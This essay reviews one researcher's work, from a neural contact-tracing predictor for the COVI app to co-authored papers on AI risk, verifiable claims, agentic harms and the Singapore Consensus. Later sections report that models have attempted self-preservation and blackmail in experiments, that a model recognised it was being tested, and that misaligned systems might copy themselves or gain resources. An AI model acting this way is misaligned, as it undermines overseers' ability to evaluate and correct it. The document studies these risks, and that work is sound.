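The predictor learned from simulated people, whose infectiousness on each day the simulator records. The researchers ran 240 simulated epidemics, 200 for training and 40 for checking, and obtained about ten million examples. They varied the conditions from run to run. Between 30% and 60% of people used the app, for instance, and people left out some of their symptoms with a probability of between 10% and 60%. The network learned by reducing its average squared error over the days:

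L = (1/14) Σ(yd − ŷd)²

Here yd is a person's true infectiousness on day d in the simulation and ŷd is the network's estimate.

This training is circular because the messages a phone receives come from the same predictor on other phones. The team had no trained predictor for the first round, so they generated messages from the true infectiousness values. With perfect information, tracing might end an epidemic within weeks, and a network trained only on such epidemics would lack data on the longer ones that its own imperfect messages allow. So the team added random errors to the true values to make them more realistic. They then ran the simulator with the trained network generating the messages, collected new data and retrained the network.

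This ADS is welcome because the app changes its data by preventing infections, but the predictor still has to cope with it. Three rounds of training helped one of the two networks, while the other stopped improving after the second, perhaps because it had begun to overfit. Maharaj notes that retraining uses a lot of data and that a method able to adapt as conditions change would be more efficient. A real app would also be harder to retrain this way, because nobody would know users' true infectiousness.

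### Results against binary tracing

The usual measure of spread is R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Any method can lower R by keeping everyone at home, so the researchers compared methods at the same average number of daily contacts.

In the simulator paper, Gupta and colleagues tested graded tracing with hand-written rules. With 60% of people using the app, the rules reduced R by 17.4% compared with no tracing, and binary tracing reduced it by 10.7%. Gains were larger in the later paper on neural networks, which Maharaj co-led and reprints in the thesis. Binary tracing had a 12% advantage over no tracing, and the two networks had advantages of 25% and 31%. An advantage of 31% means roughly that, at the level of contact where the network keeps R at 1, R would be 1.31 without tracing. Starting from 100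 cases, the fifth round of infection would then produce about 386 new cases instead of 100. With the networks, far fewer healthy people were told to quarantine than with binary tracing.

Adoption matters a great deal, because the app records an encounter only if both people use it. If 60% of people have the app and mix at random, it records about 36% of encounters. At 30% adoption, it records 9%. Since not everyone owns a smartphone, reaching 60% of the simulated population required 84% of smartphone owners to install the app. At 30% adoption, all the tracing methods still did better than no tracing, and the networks still did best, but the benefits were smaller.

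The networks learned from epidemics that followed the same rules as those in the test, so part of their lead may come from regularities that exist only in COVI-AgentSim, and they would lose this advantage outside the simulator. Hand-written rules based on medical knowledge are less exposed to this problem. *Proactive Contact Tracing* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) went back to rules, mainly because doctors and health officials can inspect them and older phones can run them quickly. The app estimates risk separately from symptoms, tests and messages, and generally uses the highest estimate. A cough alone leads to moderate advice.

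The 2023 study was larger, with 10,000 simulated people and 50 runs of 75 days for each setting. It varied adoption from 20% to 60% and the share of users likely to follow the advice on a given day from 36% to 98%. Its main measure divided the share of people infected by the average number of daily contacts, so a method did well if it prevented infections and still let people meet. Both binary and proactive tracing did better than quarantining only the households of confirmed cases. Proactive tracing was more efficient than binary tracing across a range of settings, and it led to fewer lost years of healthy life and fewer lost working hours.

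These tests support the ranking of the methods more strongly than the exact percentages. They do not establish how people would behave, because the researchers choose the adherence rate, even in the lower settings. The default setting assumes that 98% of users are likely to follow the advice on any given day. Real users might tire of changing advice, or stop entering symptoms once they notice that a fever means staying at home. Maharaj describes the neural-network study as only a first look at the machine learning side and says that a randomized trial should come next.

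### Privacy and the apps people used

COVI never had that trial because Canada chose another app and COVI was not released. The proposal had been controversial. In June 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a critical reply, *Response to Mila's Proposal for a Contact Tracing App* (Cohen, Gupta and De Gasperis, 2020). An obvious privacy objection is that COVI needed more personal information than a binary app. Symptoms and medical conditions are sensitive, and a record of who met whom would be valuable to a government, an employer or a stalker.

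The team had acknowledged such dangers from the start. Its French white paper, *Livre Blanc COVI V1* (2020), lists stigma and the misuse of personal data among the risks that such an app should reduce in advance. Maharaj is also an author of the English version, *COVI White Paper* (Alsdurf, Belliveau and colleagues, 2020). The design described in the thesis keeps the calculation on each phone and has no central record of contacts. Phones encrypt what they send, and users decide whether to share data to improve the predictor.

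This is a good answer to the fear of a central database, but private information can still leak. If someone has met only one person in two weeks and their advice suddenly becomes stricter, they can guess who is ill. Binary apps have the same weakness, though they reveal a positive test rather than a suspicion.

Field studies of contact-tracing apps in Spain, England and Wales, and Washington State support part of the team's case. Diallo and Hecking (2025) summarize them in *Network-based proactive contact tracing*. Binary tracing reduced transmission at moderate levels of adoption, but it also sent many people into precautionary quarantine, which became known as the "pingdemic". Phone-based tracing can therefore work outside a simulation, and the complaint that binary alerts are blunt was justified. Because the apps were binary, the studies don't show how well COVI's graded warnings would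 have worked.

Diallo and Hecking build on the Mila work but use much less data. They argue that symptom reports and multi-bit messages weaken privacy and are hard to fit into the Apple and Google system behind many national apps. In their method, each phone counts its owner's recent contacts, and the app asks people with high counts to reduce their contacts by some percentage, without trying to work out who is infected. It asks more people when infections are rising quickly. In simulations on four contact networks, the most efficient setting lowered the peak of the epidemic by about 40% while removing about 20% of contacts.

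Given that result, much of the benefit of early warnings may be available without asking anyone about their health. But Diallo and Hecking did not test their method against COVI's predictor, and they chose severe epidemics in which at least half the population was infectious at the peak. Their method also shifts the burden to people with many daily contacts, such as nurses and bus drivers, who would keep getting requests to reduce those contacts whether or not anyone nearby was ill.

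## Reviews and joint statements on the risks of AI

Maharaj has also written about "existential safety", which aims to prevent disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Their Future of Life Institute profile gives an ecological reason for this concern. Maharaj writes that time to adapt and multiple redundancy were crucial to life's survival through a wide range of conditions, a record that leads people to assume life will always survive. Humans are now changing the world very fast and destroying much of its diversity, and AI could speed up change "in ways we have decreasing understanding of and control over".

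The claims about adaptation and redundancy are standard ecology. If six kinds of bee pollinate the same flowers, the flowers can survive losing one. If summers warm slowly, plants can spread uphill over many generations, but not in a decade. Maharaj's claim that humans are changing the world faster than it has ever changed is too strong, because the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago altered the global climate within a few years at most.

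The argument from ecology to AI is partly literal and partly an analogy. If AI helps companies clear forests faster, the forests literally have less time to adapt. The analogy is between species and institutions like hospitals and banks. A country whose hospitals all rely on one AI model has lost redundancy, much like a meadow with one kind of bee. But people, unlike bees, can foresee a danger and prepare for it. Life has also survived every mass extinction so far, although the worst killed most species. The argument therefore gives a reason to worry about rapid change, but it does not show how likely AI is to cause extinction, and Maharaj gives no estimate.

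Maharaj's other works on these risks each have from 11 to more than 100 co-authors or fellow contributors, so their wording cannot be taken as Maharaj's personal views.

### Checking what developers claim

Many companies had published ethical principles for AI by 2020, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) argues that developers should make verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. For example, "No employee can read a user's messages" is verifiable if an outsider can inspect the system, unlike "We take privacy seriously." The paper compares this with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technology and institutions rather than an airline's publicity.

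"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes ten recommendations. Four concern institutions: third-party audits, red teaming (in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses), rewards for people who discover bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Three concern software: audit trails, methods for understanding a model's decisions, and techniques for training on private data without exposing it. The last three concern hardware and include public funding for academics' computing power, which they need to check companies' claims about very large models.

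Maharaj is eleventh of the 59 authors, who are listed roughly in order of contribution. Authorship does not imply agreement with the whole text, except for the five lead authors.

Maharaj was also one of 12 authors of a shorter article in *Science*, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), which kept the seven institutional and software measures and examined why developers might not adopt them. Incident sharing is a collective action problem. Suppose each of three companies has had one accident, and disclosing it would cost that company $3 million in lost business but save each of its two rivals $2 million. If all three disclose, each loses $3 million and saves $4 million. But a company that stays silent while the others disclose saves $4 million and loses nothing, so all three are tempted to stay silent. Avin and colleagues suggest that, until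 regulators require disclosure, companies could report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party, which would lower the cost of disclosing them.

They also point out that audits build trust only if the auditors are trustworthy and a failed audit has consequences.

### Systems that act by themselves

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) tried to anticipate the harms from systems that act with little human direction. The paper gives the clearest record of Maharaj's part in any of this joint work. Maharaj and Alan Chan are the only two of its 22 authors credited with major contributions to both the framing and the writing.

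Chan and colleagues name four features that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. They do not draw a line between agents and other systems. In the table's hypothetical examples, the town with the flood model also lets an AI system run its floodgates.

| Feature | Meaning | Floodgate example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People give the system a goal without saying how to reach it | The council asks it to keep the town dry |
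| Directness of impact | The system affects the world without a person in between | It opens and closes the gates itself |
| Goal-directedness | The system acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective | It tries to maximize the number of dry days |
| Long-term planning | The system's decisions depend on one another over time | It empties a reservoir now to make room for next month's rain |

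A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but it has little agency in this sense because it follows fixed instructions. The floodgate system could keep the town dry by flooding farms downstream, which its instructions neither require nor forbid.

Chan and colleagues worry most about harms that build up slowly across a society. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. If such software added one percentage point to rent rises each year, few tenants would notice at first, but after ten years rents would be about 10% higher than they would have been without it. Incident reports might never record this harm, because no single decision would look like an accident.

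Another concern is the loss of collective control. Institutions may hand decisions to AI systems one at a time because each handover saves money, until nobody can explain the overall plan. Or the few companies that own the systems may gain too much power.

Some critics reply that AI agency is a myth that hides the people responsible. Chan and colleagues share the concern about responsibility but defend calling AI systems agents. They argue that this need not excuse the makers, since an employer can be liable for harm done by an employee. They add that people who insist software can't have agency may not notice when they give up their own agency.

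Like Maharaj's thesis, the paper suggests testing systems in simulations before release. It also raises the possibility of barring systems above an agreed level of agency from sectors such as energy, health care and criminal justice. That would require a way to measure agency, which the paper leaves to later research.

### The case for preparing early

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warned of large-scale loss of life and human extinction. *Science* published the final version in May 2024, with Maharaj as one of 25 authors.

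The argument starts from the speed of progress. Each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied, these figures give roughly a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. Companies were also trying to build systems that pursue goals by themselves. Such a system may pursue the wrong goal because of a specification gap or distributional shift, both problems that Maharaj's thesis describes. A capable system with the wrong goal might acquire money, gain allies or copy itself to other computers. Companies and governments might also give AI control voluntarily, to avoid falling behind competitors who already had.

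Each step is uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues say that they do not know how AI will develop. They argue for early preparation because being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too soon. Suppose that safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. The safeguards are worth their cost on average if

pL > C

A very large potential loss can justify action even when its probability is small. But someone who thinks the probability is tiny, or that the safeguards would not work, can still reject that conclusion. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this dispute by proposing rules that take effect only when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so people who disagree about the probability can support the same rules. The rules still depend on good tests, and they acknowledge that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably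 rule one out.

The paper therefore proposes that developers carry the burden of proof. A developer would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Until regulation is ready, companies should make "if-then" commitments, which state what they will do if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. The paper also calls for outside auditors with deep access to models, legal liability for foreseeable harm, and government powers to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

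The paper calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. The gap suggests that safety is seriously neglected, though one figure measures spending and the other publications.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers the research half of that programme in much more detail. Maharaj was on the eight-member planning committee that designed a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025. The final text divides technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release.

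It argues that rivals can cooperate by sharing some safety research without giving up much advantage. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information, because a crash damages confidence in flying generally. Likewise, AI companies might share risk thresholds or reports of serious accidents.

A second conference in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with contributors from 13 countries. Maharaj sat on its 14-member steering committee. This time the committee is described as commenting on the draft along with everyone else at the conference, so the text is harder to credit to its members.

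The largest change in structure concerns societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm when prevention fails.

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | One paragraph at the end of the part on control | One of four main parts |
| Monitoring how AI spreads and who uses it | A separate topic under control | Part of societal resilience |
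| Preparing for harm | A general call to protect economic, biological and information systems and coordinate responses | Specific aims for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, plus public education and institutional recovery |
| AI agents in society | Research on how norms and institutions might adapt | Work on agents' identities, reputations, contracts and markets |

Some of this growth is reorganization, since the earlier edition already covered ecosystem monitoring and incident response elsewhere. But the contributors also give a new reason for the emphasis, which is that growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention is not enough. For example, anyone can download and modify open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards, and developers cannot recall the models. The 2026 edition puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If someone uses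 one to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital needs quick repairs and a backup system.

This resembles Maharaj's point about redundancy, but the idea may not have come from them. Bengio and colleagues had already listed resilience among their research challenges, and many contributors work on it.

The 2026 edition has a companion report on autonomous agents, whose use rose sharply in 2025. Chan and colleagues had expected this growth but did not predict that far more agentic systems would arrive soon. The companion report sets out ten principles. Under least privilege, for instance, an agent that books a company's travel should be able to open calendars but not payroll records. An agent's actions should also be recorded and traceable to an identity, and someone should be able to interrupt it. Other principles cover testing before deployment, resistance to attack, monitoring during use,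 understandable behaviour and human oversight.

Multi-agent stability is among the hardest principles to put into practice. According to the 2025 edition, a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. In the terms of Maharaj's earlier work, this is auto-induced distributional shift, because the cars change the traffic they have to handle.

Newer models also complicate Maharaj's proposals on testing, because some can detect a test and behave differently during it. The small recommenders in Maharaj's experiments could not do this. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. A sandbox for a current model therefore has to be realistic enough that the model cannot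 distinguish it from ordinary use.

### Which proposals developers and governments adopted

Several of these proposals are now at least partly common practice. Twitter offered rewards in 2021 to people who found bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and Anthropic expanded a programme of rewards for finding safety flaws in 2024. Governments also run red-teaming exercises. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes one with participants from 14 countries. Third-party audits exist, but the 2026 edition calls the field immature. It also still lists shared incident reporting as a priority, five years after Avin and colleagues described the obstacle.

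OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published frameworks that link safety measures to dangerous capabilities, much like the proposed if-then commitments. Some date from 2023, around the time of the preprint, so the paper may not have prompted them. Outsiders have since examined such frameworks, for example in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires risk assessment. The one-third spending target seems to have fared worse. According to the 2026 edition, investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

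*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market still does not reward trustworthy developers, because buyers cannot tell responsible AI from AI that only appears responsible. If that is right, more audits will help only when buyers can understand the results and regulators act on them.

### Do extreme warnings distract from present harms?

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including Bengio and Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Snyder (2023) reported in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* that many Canadian AI leaders disagreed, and that some expected apocalyptic warnings to delay necessary rules for AI. Nicole Janssen of the company AltaML called the statement "outlandish".

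Bengio and colleagues answer that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions, so society does not have to choose which to address. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the US and the UK, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about current problems.

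This is good evidence against the claim that such warnings make readers forget present harms. It is less informative about legislators with time for only one bill, or funders with a fixed budget. The Singapore documents are somewhat reassuring because the 2026 edition covers sexual deepfakes and harm to vulnerable chatbot users as well as loss of control. But that edition excludes narrow systems, so it does not cover a purpose-built hiring model that discriminates, and would not cover COVI.

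Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, but that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. People who take extreme risks seriously may therefore win more support for regulation by talking about ordinary ones.

### Is AI an ordinary technology?

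Another group of critics expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and thinks society can manage it with familiar tools such as product safety law. Bengio and colleagues accept much of the comparison, and model their proposed regulation on the rules for medicine, finance and nuclear power. They think advanced AI differs because it could act autonomously, improve explosively, work against its operators and cause irreversible damage.

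The evidence for these differences is uneven. Autonomous agents are now widely used. The 2026 edition reports that models have attempted self-preservation and blackmail under specific circumstances in controlled experiments. It treats an unmanageable "intelligence explosion" as a possibility for researchers to assess. No one has irreversibly lost control of an AI system.

Supporters of both views can favour incident reporting and resilience, which are useful whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, favours the "normal technology" view and is also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The disagreement matters more for powers to license or halt development, which are costly if the danger never comes but may arrive too late if governments wait for proof.

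### What a consensus can hide

Long lists of authors can make a position look more settled than it is. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that agreement on ethical principles can hide deeper disagreements, and noted that Western academics and technology employees had written many of those principles. The Singapore documents are open to the same criticism. Two researchers can endorse the same list of topics even if one would spend most of the funding on loss of control and the other on child safety.

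The 2026 edition says that its contributors disagree about how to rank the priorities. They wrote it in English, and it notes that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and have little part in the discussion. The documents are therefore better evidence that these topics deserve research than of how much research each one deserves.

Both editions also leave out policy research, which made agreement easier. Yet the 2026 contributors conclude that technical solutions are far from sufficient. They write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but that market incentives to do so were too weak.
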